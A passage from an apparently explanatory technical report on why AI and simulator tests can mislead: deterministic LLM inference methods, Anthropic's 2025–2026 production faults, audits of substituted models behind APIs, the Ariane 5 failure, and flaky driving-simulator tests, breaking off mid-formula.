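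*Batch-invariant kernels* fix the order of addition by always dividing a sum in the same way, whatever the size of the batch. Attention is the hardest operation to make batch-invariant, because its sums grow with the length of the text. A standard kernel chooses the number of pieces to keep the GPU busy, so it might divide 1,000 stored tokens into four pieces of 250. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the pieces instead. With pieces of 256 tokens, the same 1,000 tokens always divide into three full pieces and one of 232.

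Deterministic processing is slower because the kernel can no longer divide the work in the fastest way. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each from a small model on one GPU. The standard software, vLLM, took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42. The company had not tried hard to optimise the deterministic software and described the result as "not disastrous". Both vLLM and SGLang have since added deterministic modes of this kind.

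Researchers have also looked for ways to keep the fast kernels. LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues built at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, lets the server make rounding differences and then corrects them:

1. The server generates tokens in the normal way, in whatever batches the traffic produces.
2. After a set number of tokens, the same model recomputes them together in a pass that always has the same shape, and therefore always adds in the same order.
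3. The server releases the tokens that match. At the first mismatch it keeps the recomputed token, throws away everything after it and continues from there.

The server also replaces the intermediate results it had stored for those tokens, since small errors in them could affect later tokens. Checking tokens is faster than generating them because a model can process many known tokens at once but has to generate new ones one by one. In tests by Gond and colleagues, more than half of the requests needed no correction. The main choice is how many tokens to check together. The server had to redo 6.8% of its tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46.4% when it checked 256, because it discards everything after a mismatch. Requests that do not need to be repeatable can skip the check.

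CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues at Nanjing University, Tencent and Peking University, keeps the batch the same size instead. It processes each new prompt on its own, then pads the batch with dummy entries to a fixed size (256 in their tests) when generating replies. This works because most standard kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the total size stays the same. CoRun also ties the random numbers for sampling to the request rather than to its position in the batch. Otherwise, a request that changed position when a neighbour finished could draw different random numbers, even with the same seed.

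In their tests, CoRun processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It does worst when traffic is light, because the server is then processing mostly dummy entries. With a single active request and a batch padded beyond 64, it was slower than the batch-invariant mode. BlockLock, which Qi and colleagues built, also holds the shape constant, but only has to do so for requests that need protection. BlockLock does not guarantee the same result at different batch sizes, so the operator has to keep to one size.

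### Does batch invariance suit live servers?

Gond and colleagues call batch-invariant computation "a poor fit for real LLM serving systems". Their main objection is that one user's need for a repeatable reply slows down everyone else. In their test, a server handling 11 ordinary requests generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 had to be deterministic, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens per second. Their system, LLM-42, generated 911 because it checked only that one request. They also object to having to write and maintain a second set of kernels for each new model and type of hardware. They argue that most users don't need bit-for-bit repeatability and that creative work benefits from variety.

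Batch invariance removes only the variation that comes from arithmetic, so an operator who wants varied replies can still get them by sampling with a different seed each time.

Zhao and colleagues agree that the kernels are slow and measured throughput losses of up to 74%. But they found that LLM-42 was even slower when every request had to be deterministic, as in a large evaluation. It discarded 18% of its tokens on Qwen3-8B and 45% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The larger model sends each token through only a few of its many components, called experts, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that a tiny numerical change can send a token to different experts. Gond and colleagues had found that LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on Llama-3.1-8B in all but one workload, even when every request was deterministic. The teams used different models and compared LLM-42 against different software, so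 both results may be right for their own set-ups.

They disagree less about when to use each method. Zhao and colleagues recommend CoRun for large offline jobs, and accept that LLM-42 is better for live services whose traffic rises and falls or where few requests need repeatable outputs. LLM-42 also has drawbacks in live use, because in the prototype each check briefly pauses all requests on the server, and the server cannot reuse stored work from earlier turns of a conversation.

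The newest results weaken the case against batch invariance. Xin and colleagues argue that existing deterministic modes are slow because they allow only one conservative kernel for each operation. Many fast kernels already add numbers in an order that does not depend on the batch, but the server switches between kernels as the batch grows. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, finds the few values in the kernel-selection software that depend on the batch and fixes them in advance.

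On two models running on four GPUs, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, while the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. At Detent's speeds, an operator could make every request repeatable, and the complaint that one user slows down the rest would mostly no longer apply.

Xin and colleagues got these figures, however, by tuning Detent separately for each load. Processing took only 1% to 3% longer with one set of values for all loads of the same type, but could take more than four times as long with values tuned for another type of traffic. The guarantee holds only while the values stay fixed, so an operator who retunes the server because its traffic has changed may change the model's replies.

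A company that tests a model in a deterministic mode for repeatability but deploys it in the standard mode has tested a different configuration from the one its users get. Repeating the Feynman prompt 1,000 times in a deterministic mode produces the same text every time, so the tester learns nothing about the other texts users might see. To estimate how often a reply goes wrong on a busy server, the tester has to run the standard mode under realistic, varying load and count the failures.

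### What "deterministic" guarantees

The deterministic modes had no formal definition of what they were supposed to achieve until *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) supplied one. Under this definition, a system is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and starting sampler state, sent to the same model in the same configuration, always get bit-identical logits and identical tokens at every position that both replies reach. This must hold whatever other requests the server is handling and whatever it has stored from earlier ones.

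The definition covers more than batch size because a server can vary its work in other ways. Qin and colleagues tested four of them:

- Batch: the server processes the prompt alone or with others.
- Chunks: it reads a long prompt all at once or in pieces.
- Reading or writing: it computes the logits for a stretch of text while reading it as part of a prompt, or while generating it one token at a time.
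- Stored work: it starts from nothing, or reuses results from an earlier request that began with the same text.

They ran these tests on vLLM's batch-invariant mode and SGLang's deterministic mode, each with two versions of the attention software, FlashAttention-3 (FA3) and Triton. On Llama3.1-8B, three of the four settings matched on every comparison. SGLang with Triton matched on all the batch and chunk comparisons, but on only 3 of the 384 that compared reading with writing, and on 13 of the 14 that involved stored work. On Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google, all four settings had mismatches in every category:

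| Gemma3-4B: matching comparisons | Batch (of 296) | Chunks (of 90) | Reading or writing (of 384) | Stored work (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

Part of the explanation is how the software handles attention limited to a window of preceding text. With FA3, both programs use a length limit for the whole batch to decide whether to apply the window, and that decision also changes how the kernel divides its sums. One long prompt in the batch can therefore change the arithmetic for a short one.

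These numbers do not measure how often Gemma's replies change. The tests required every logit to match to the last bit, and most tiny differences do not change the top token. Qin and colleagues also used random sequences of tokens as prompts and chose lengths near the points where the software changes its behaviour. They note that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug. But a developer who turns on a deterministic mode and sees identical replies from one model could be wrong to assume the same for the next one.

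Qin and colleagues' system, Vosti, produced matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. It chooses its kernels once, based on the model and the hardware, and never changes them in response to traffic. Qin and colleagues also used a computer to prove that, assuming the compiler and GPU behave as expected, scheduling and stored work cannot change a request's logits. Vosti generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it was slower than the standard modes and SGLang's deterministic mode. It runs on only one GPU.

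The proof applies to one fixed configuration. Logits may still differ on another type of GPU, with another compiler version or in another number format, so the proof does not rule out the differences that Yuan and colleagues found between GPU types. A company that tests on one kind of hardware and deploys on another still has to compare the two.

The proof also doesn't show that the replies are right. Qin and colleagues write, "A consistently incorrect implementation can still be deterministic." Their extreme example is a server that gives every token a logit of zero and always outputs token number zero. It meets the definition but never produces a sensible reply. A server with a subtler fault, such as the one Anthropic found in 2025 in the operation that picks out the highest-scoring tokens (top-k), would also meet the definition if it went wrong in the same way every time.

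## When the product in use differs from the product tested

A developer can test a model by sending prompts straight to a server, but most users reach it through a product. Several layers of software and hardware sit between the model's weights and the user's answer, and each can change the answer:

- The product adds a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see.
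- A context manager decides how much of the earlier conversation the model receives.
- Default settings control such things as the temperature and how long the model reasons before it answers.
- A router chooses which server handles the request.
- An *inference engine*, such as vLLM or SGLang, loads the weights and generates the text.
- A compiler translates the engine's code into instructions for a particular kind of chip.

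If each of these six had only two versions, there would be 64 combinations, and a test covers only the combination it ran on. Real services have more combinations than that. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), the company runs its Claude models on three families of chips and offers them through its own service and two cloud platforms.

The choice of engine alone can change a model's test results. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models on five engines and a reference library, using the same weights, prompts and GPU, with greedy decoding and one request at a time. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% with the reference library and 61.9% with the Ollama engine. The two setups gave different answers to 27% of the questions, so the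 gap in scores understates how much the answers changed. On a set of adversarial prompts, the same model's vulnerability varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines.

These were among the largest effects. For the three Qwen3 models in the study, GSM8K scores varied by less than half a point. Pape and colleagues traced the differences partly to numerical drift from speed optimisations and partly to engines' default adjustments to the logits, which a developer can correct only if they know which engine produced the score. In a survey of 35,000 machine-learning papers, Pape and colleagues found that researchers rarely report the engine.

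### Three server faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three separate faults in its servers.

One was a routing error. The router sent some ordinary short requests to servers that the company was preparing so that its Sonnet 4 model could read up to a million tokens at once, and this degraded the replies. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing misrouted more of them. The share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. The router also tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud platform, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a tester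 who used that platform would probably have missed it.

A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The remaining fault was in how the servers picked out the most likely tokens. For speed, the TPU servers used an *approximate top-k* operation, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared at temperature 0 and added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens highest. In August 2025, they rewrote the code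 to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround.

The workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug. Without it, approximate top-k could pick entirely the wrong tokens, though this happened only when the model was set up in particular ways and the batch was of particular sizes. The bug could discard the most probable token, a much larger error than the slight differences correct code can produce at different batch sizes. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. The company switched to exact top-k.

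Anthropic had checked its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released them to small "canary" groups first. Its evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, a reply with a stray Thai word would still get full credit on a benchmark that scores only the final answer.

Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and they all fail, the average score falls by at most 0.8 percentage points. A score of 80% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so noise can hide the drop.

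User complaints were also hard to interpret because the symptoms differed between platforms and privacy controls limited which conversations the engineers could read. When complaints spiked on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them to the load-balancing change. A test sent directly to a correctly configured server cannot find a routing error. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems.

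### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described another set of overlapping problems, this time caused by changes to the product around the model. The servers were working properly, and developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's application programming interface (API) were unaffected.

The earliest change lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits sometimes made the program look frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices about the setting, but most users kept the new default, and the company later changed it back. In this case the tests had shown the drop in intelligence, but Anthropic misjudged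 how much users would mind it.

A bug in context management was harder to find. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can use it on later turns. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour of inactivity, engineers wrote code to clear the old reasoning once. Instead, the code cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even the reasoning from the current task. Users saw the agent repeat itself, forget things and make odd tool choices.

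The bug got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which a short test would not reproduce. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal version and changed how the server queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

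The last change was a system prompt instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and a large enough set of evaluations will produce some drops by chance, but a drop on both models is less likely to be a coincidence. Anthropic removed the instruction and now plans to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers get.

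### Does an outside provider run the same model?

Unlike Anthropic, which could inspect its own servers, a customer who uses a model through another company's API usually can't inspect the servers it runs on. The provider may have *quantised* the weights (stored them with fewer digits to save money) or replaced the model with a cheaper one.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a statistical question. An auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several replies from each, and tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. Their best test compares replies to the same prompt position by position and counts the matches. If $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average number of matches between two reference replies, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ the average between two API replies, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ the average between one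 of each, the distance is

$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

Suppose these averages are 12, 14 and 10. The distance is then 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If the two sources were the same, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. The auditor can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times, recalculating the distance each time, to see how large a distance chance could produce.

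With an average of ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a typical alteration, such as quantisation, about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 *endpoints*, each a particular Llama model from a particular provider. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo did, which is an entirely different model. The test can detect a difference but not whether the replies are worse.

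Endpoints also change over time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They had no independent record to check these against, and two of the providers they contacted declined to give details. Another method needs only the tokens, not their probabilities. It uses prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied, because even a small change to the model can break the tie. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* and found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model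 to an entirely different model.

For agents, differences in tool use matter most. *DiFR* (2025) cites evaluations in which some providers of the open model Kimi K2 reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference on rough measures of tool calling.

The results are worse for unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of these services, which they call "shadow APIs", in the code of 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. A fingerprinting tool, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions, matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a model other than the one advertised. When Zhang and colleagues tried the tool on endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Model equality testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%.

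A model could match the expected fingerprint and still behave differently. The tool identified Gemini-2.5-flash correctly at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through the resellers and 83.8% through Google's official API. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. Under one type of attack, the official model's replies had a harmfulness score of 0.90 and the resellers' about 0.67, so a safety test run through a reseller would have understated the risk of the official product.

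Newer audits, including the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), also try to catch providers that replace the model on only some requests. This is difficult because honest providers also differ from one another in temperature, default prompts and other settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that when adapted versions of the rank-based test and model equality testing had to tolerate those differences, neither could detect a provider that replaced the model on 10% of 200 requests.

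The method in *API-TAIL* scores how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for shifts that affect all the replies, and counts the replies that still look very unusual. It caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on any of 26 honest endpoints. In one setting, though, it never caught a swap to the previous release of the same model. *KBF* (2026), which uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint, reports detecting all 155 substitutions it tested, with no false alarms on 16 controls, but 16 controls are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

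A customer who suspects fraud needs an audit that ignores honest differences in settings. But a developer who wants to apply a safety result to a deployed product needs one that detects them, because a different system prompt or temperature could change the result even if the weights are the same.

### The part missing from the Ariane 5 simulations

Engineers made a similar mistake with the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds into its launch sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and movement. Its software was almost the same as on the earlier Ariane 4. It tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the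 number was too large, and the unit shut down. The backup ran the same software and had just failed in the same way. The main computer then read diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that did not exist. The faulty code aligned the unit before lift-off and served no purpose in flight.

Before the launch, engineers had run many simulations of the complete flight with much of the real equipment connected. But they replaced both inertial units with software that simulated their output, so the faulty conversion never ran. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered the units fully qualified by separate tests and doubted that the test electronics could supply precise enough signals. The separate tests had not used Ariane 5's trajectory, because the unit's specification did not include it.

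The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted the engineers' reasons for leaving the unit out of the full simulations as technically valid, but thought it risky to assume that separate tests or use on Ariane 4 had validated it. The Board would have preferred to give up some accuracy in the simulation and test the whole system together. It wrote, "Had the system been included, the failure could have been detected." It was more definite that a ground test of the unit alone, using simulated signals from the predicted flight, would have exposed the fault. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

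An AI developer takes the same risk by testing an agent with a simple substitute for its context manager because the real one has passed its own tests.

### What staged release and monitoring can recover

In a *staged release*, a company gives a change to a small share of users, watches for problems, and then extends it to more. This tests the real product under real traffic, so testers don't have to guess which layer to include. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic said it would use gradual rollouts and *soak periods* (waiting times before a wider release) for any change that might reduce intelligence.

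A staged release reveals a fault only if the small group that receives it first encounters the conditions that cause the fault. A one-hour soak test could not reveal a bug that starts after an hour of inactivity. A lightly loaded canary server might never reach the batch sizes that trigger a compiler bug. Staging a model's release also doesn't test a load-balancing change made weeks later, which needs its own staged release.

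Monitoring can catch some later changes. Sending the letter "x" to an endpoint every hour, for example, would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. But a prompt sent straight to the API bypasses the product, so this check could not have found the Claude Code bug. It also detects only changes, so it would miss a fault that was there from the start.

In both of Anthropic's cases, user complaints prompted the investigation. The six changes were live for between four days and almost five weeks before the first fix or reversal:

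| Change | Went live | First fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Output corruption | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Top-k fault | 26 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 9 |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Cleared reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Shorter replies | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

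Staged release and monitoring reveal a fault only after it has reached a user. That may be acceptable when the harm is a worse answer the user can reject. It is much less acceptable for an agent that could delete a customer's only copy of a database, because the first observed failure may be irreversible. Before release, the company has to rely on tests of the complete product, with the same build, prompts, settings and routing that users will get.

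## How far driving and robot simulators agree with themselves and with the world

Even a test of the complete product can mislead if the simulated surroundings respond differently from the real ones. Driving and robotics researchers have checked for this by comparing a simulator with itself, with other simulators, and with real vehicles and robots. Only the comparison with real vehicles and robots measures fidelity, but the other two cost much less and can still reveal unreliable test results.

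### Why identical scenarios end differently

A test is *flaky* if it can pass on one run and fail on the next when nobody has changed the software or the scenario. Many driving simulators, including CARLA, run on game engines, whose designers cared more about speed than about exact repetition. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, describe the loop at the centre of such an engine. It reads the inputs, moves every object forward by a short *physics step*, draws the scene and starts again. Small differences can enter this loop in several ways:

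- Many games make each physics step as long as the previous frame took, so a busy computer takes longer steps. At 20 m/s, a car moves 1 m in a step of 0.05 seconds and 2 m in a step of 0.1 seconds, which can change where the engine detects a collision. Testers can avoid this by fixing the step.
- The operating system decides which task runs first and on which processor core. A change in scheduling can change the order of additions, and with it the rounding, as a change in batch size can on a language-model server.
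- Some code schedules events by the computer's clock when it should use the simulated one. The result then depends on how fast the computer is.
- A robot's camera, controller and motors exchange messages, and a message can arrive late. The controller may then steer by a slightly different image from the one it used in the last run.

Traffic can magnify tiny differences between simulation runs. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, describe a CARLA scenario in which the test car meets a red car at a four-way stop. Ten runs produced four different outcomes: the test car got through safely, got stuck facing the red car, hit the red car, or got stuck and then hit both the red car and a motorcyclist. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that the cars arrived in slightly different positions each time.

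### CARLA without an AI driver

Chance and colleagues tested CARLA without an AI driver to separate the simulator's variation from the driving software's. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed paths at a T-junction in six scenarios, each run 1,000 times. Other programs kept the computer busy to varying degrees. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each car's or pedestrian's position across the runs and reported the largest value at any moment. They set a tolerance of 1 cm to tell a collision from a near miss.

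The two scenarios with only pedestrians repeated almost perfectly. All four scenarios with cars exceeded the tolerance, and the worst, in which a car hit a pedestrian, reached a deviation of 59 cm. Most of the variation between runs came from collisions and heavy load on the computer. In the worst scenario, a second car that was not involved in the collision also began to vary about five seconds later.

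When Chance and colleagues ignored everything after a collision and kept the load to 75% or less, the largest deviation was 0.98 cm, just inside the tolerance. A developer working within those limits can test whether a car avoids a pedestrian, but not whether it stops after hitting one.

Large deviations can also be rare. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost exactly and three were off by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a tester who does only 100 runs has a 74% probability ($0.997^{100}$) of seeing no large deviation. Chance and colleagues therefore reported the maximum deviation rather than an average, which would have hidden the three bad runs.

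These measurements come from one computer and an old version of CARLA, so the 75% limit may not hold elsewhere. Chance and colleagues recommend that testers measure the variation on their own machines.

### How often the verdict changes

Because a car can drift by a few centimetres without changing the result of a test, Osikowicz and colleagues looked at the safety violations a test would report. They divided a standard CARLA benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes and ran each one ten times with the same driving model, TransFuser++. In 40 scenarios (31.3%), the number of violations of at least one safety rule differed between runs. Collisions with other vehicles varied the most.

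The 31.3% figure can include cases where the verdict stayed the same, since a car that hits one vehicle in the first run and two in the second has failed both times. In the least stable scenario, the variation came from how collisions were counted. A bug made the car drive through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA's collision count ranged from zero to five.

Osikowicz and colleagues ran the same kind of test on MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, and all 200 scenarios repeated exactly, down to the path of every vehicle. This shows that flakiness is avoidable, but the two results are not directly comparable because MetaDrive's scenarios had no pedestrians or cyclists and used a different driving model.

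Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, counted how often a test's verdict changed between repeated runs. They used five set-ups across the CARLA and BeamNG simulators, with 1,000 tests in each except the slow Transfuser set-up, which had 100. They ran every test ten times and fixed the random seeds wherever the simulators allowed it. In four of the set-ups they checked four requirements: stay in lane, keep clear of other vehicles, keep clear of fixed objects, and arrive on time. In the simplest set-up they checked only lane-keeping.

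| Simulator and driver | Tests whose verdict changed, by requirement |
|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 4% to 16% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 0% to 6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 0% to 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot | 22% to 74% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot alone on a single-lane road | 1% |

The last two rows use the same simulator and driver, so a developer cannot assume that a flakiness rate measured on an empty road will hold in a town. The rate also depends on the driver. For lane-keeping in CARLA, the verdict changed in 40% of tests with Transfuser and 1.2% with Pylot. Transfuser is a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands, and Amini and colleagues think that slight changes in the images directly affect the steering. Pylot uses several networks followed by a conventional controller, which can smooth out some of their errors.

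### Should testers throw flaky tests away?

Some researchers discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky and leaves them out of its dataset. Discarding a flaky test makes sense if the simulator malfunctioned. To find out how often that happens, Amini and colleagues watched videos of ten runs of each of 40 flaky CARLA tests.

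Only one test showed something physically impossible, when the streets vanished from under the car. In 11 others, vehicles behaved erratically, for example by spinning round. The remaining 28 showed ordinary driving with outcomes that varied, such as a car that sometimes hit another vehicle. Discarding these would remove many of the close calls in which a small change decides whether there is a crash. Small changes are common in real traffic, so a developer has good reason to keep such tests and record how often each one fails.

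A single run per test also misses many failures. In BeamNG, Amini and colleagues found 240 lane-keeping failures when they ran 1,000 random tests once each, and 669 when they ran each test ten times and counted it as failed if any run failed. With Pylot in CARLA, the number of tests that found a collision or near-collision with another vehicle rose from 19 to 66. The higher counts show how many scenarios could produce a failure in the simulator, not how often a car would fail on the road.

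### Finding the cause of a failure that comes and goes

Engineers often look for the cause of a failure by shortening the test to the part that triggers it. In the standard method, *delta debugging*, they remove part of the test, run the rest and keep the cut if the failure still occurs. If a flaky test passes after a cut, one run can't show whether the cut removed the cause or the system passed by chance.

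Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, run a test repeatedly, 30 times by default, instead of once. They first group the original test's failures by type, to avoid confusing one fault with another, and then accept a shorter test only if it reproduces the chosen type often enough. A faster version makes several cuts based on single runs, checks them later with repeated runs, and undoes them if the check fails.

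One of their examples is a small rover that follows a circuit and leaves it at the 17th of 20 recorded points:

1. The program drops the points after the failure, since they can't have caused it.
2. It starts the rover at point 9 instead of point 1, and the failure still occurs.
3. It starts the rover at point 13, and the failure still occurs.
4. It starts the rover at point 15, and the failure disappears.
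5. It goes back a little and finds that starting at point 14 is enough.

An engineer now has to examine four points instead of 20. In experiments on three simulated circuits, the shortened tests typically reproduced the rover's failure every time on two and more than 80% of the time on the third. Valle and colleagues found that shortened tests often reproduced a failure more reliably than the originals, and suggest this is because the rover has less time to wander off course before the difficult stretch. That makes the shortened test better for repairing the fault, but its failure rate is a poor guide to how often the rover would fail on a full circuit.

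The variation can also come from the system being tested. Valle and colleagues tested software that assigns elevators to passengers. The simulator was deterministic, but the software made random choices. In a third system, a robot arm controlled by the AI model GR00T N1.7, most of the variation came from random noise that the model uses to generate movements. A deterministic simulator would not make either system repeatable, and the real elevator or arm would vary as well.

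### One simulator against another

If a car fails in one simulator, a developer can run the same scenario in a second one to see whether the failure depends on the first simulator's peculiarities. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) did this with BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*. They tested three neural networks that steer a car along a lane. Each test used a winding road with no other traffic, and the car failed if it strayed more than 2.2 m from the centre of the lane. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in the other two.

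Sorokin and colleagues' program searches for roads that make the car fail. It can use one simulator, or run every road in two and favour those where the car fails in both. To check the results, they reran a sample of the failures five times in each simulator not used in the search, and called a failure valid only if it occurred in every rerun.

On average, 47% of the failures found with single simulators were valid, compared with 70% of those found with pairs. An older method, which searches in two simulators separately and then compares the results, reached 65%. Part of the advantage of pairs over single simulators comes from the design. A failure found with a pair has already occurred in two of the three simulators and has to recur in only one more, while a failure found with a single simulator has to recur in two.

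The averages also hide large differences between the networks. With BeamNG and Donkey as the pair, 99% of failures were valid for one network, DAVE-2, but only about 25% were valid for another, TCP. With BeamNG and Udacity, 55% were valid for DAVE-2 and 80% for TCP. A developer therefore can't rely on the same pair of simulators being best for every driving system. Pairs also don't always save time. For DAVE-2, single simulators found their first valid failure after 22% to 26% of the search time, on average, while pairs needed 35% to 56%. For TCP, the pairs were faster.

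Sorokin and colleagues examined some of the disagreements by hand. In BeamNG, the car sometimes moved into the left lane on a short stretch before a left turn, which it did not do in Donkey. The car in Udacity could not steer as sharply as the others, which may explain many of the failures that occurred only in Udacity. A developer who used only Udacity might have tried to fix a driving network that had nothing wrong with it.

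"Valid" here means that the simulators agree. The study included no real car. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, so they may share errors. All three simulators showed the same sunny weather and the same asphalt road through green grass, so none would reveal a failure caused by a low sun blinding the car's camera.

How much a second simulator adds depends on whether its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose that each of two simulators passes 10% of the scenarios that would fail on a real road. Both will pass only 1% of these scenarios if their errors are independent, but 10% if they make the same errors, in which case the second simulator adds nothing. Sorokin and colleagues also confirmed only failures, so their validity rates don't measure how many of the roads that passed in one simulator would fail in another or in the world,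 which matters more for false clearances.

### Simulated tests on a real track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues used a simulator to find safe and unsafe cases in which a pedestrian crosses in front of a self-driving car, then recreated some of them with a real car on a test track. Of the recreated cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, so about one in 15 simulated passes was wrong.

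The simulator was useful for choosing what to test on the track, since cases that failed in simulation were far more likely to fail there too. But the track tests were few and involved one car, so the percentages are rough and don't describe driving simulators in general. A false clearance rate near one in 15 would also be far too high to rely on simulation alone for a system that will meet thousands of pedestrians.

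### Does the better robot in simulation win in reality?

Developers often use a simulator to choose between several versions of a system. The simulated scores can then be wrong as long as they put the versions in the right order. *Rank correlation* measures how well the order holds. If $d_i$ is the difference between the simulated and real rank of version $i$, and there are $n$ versions with no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

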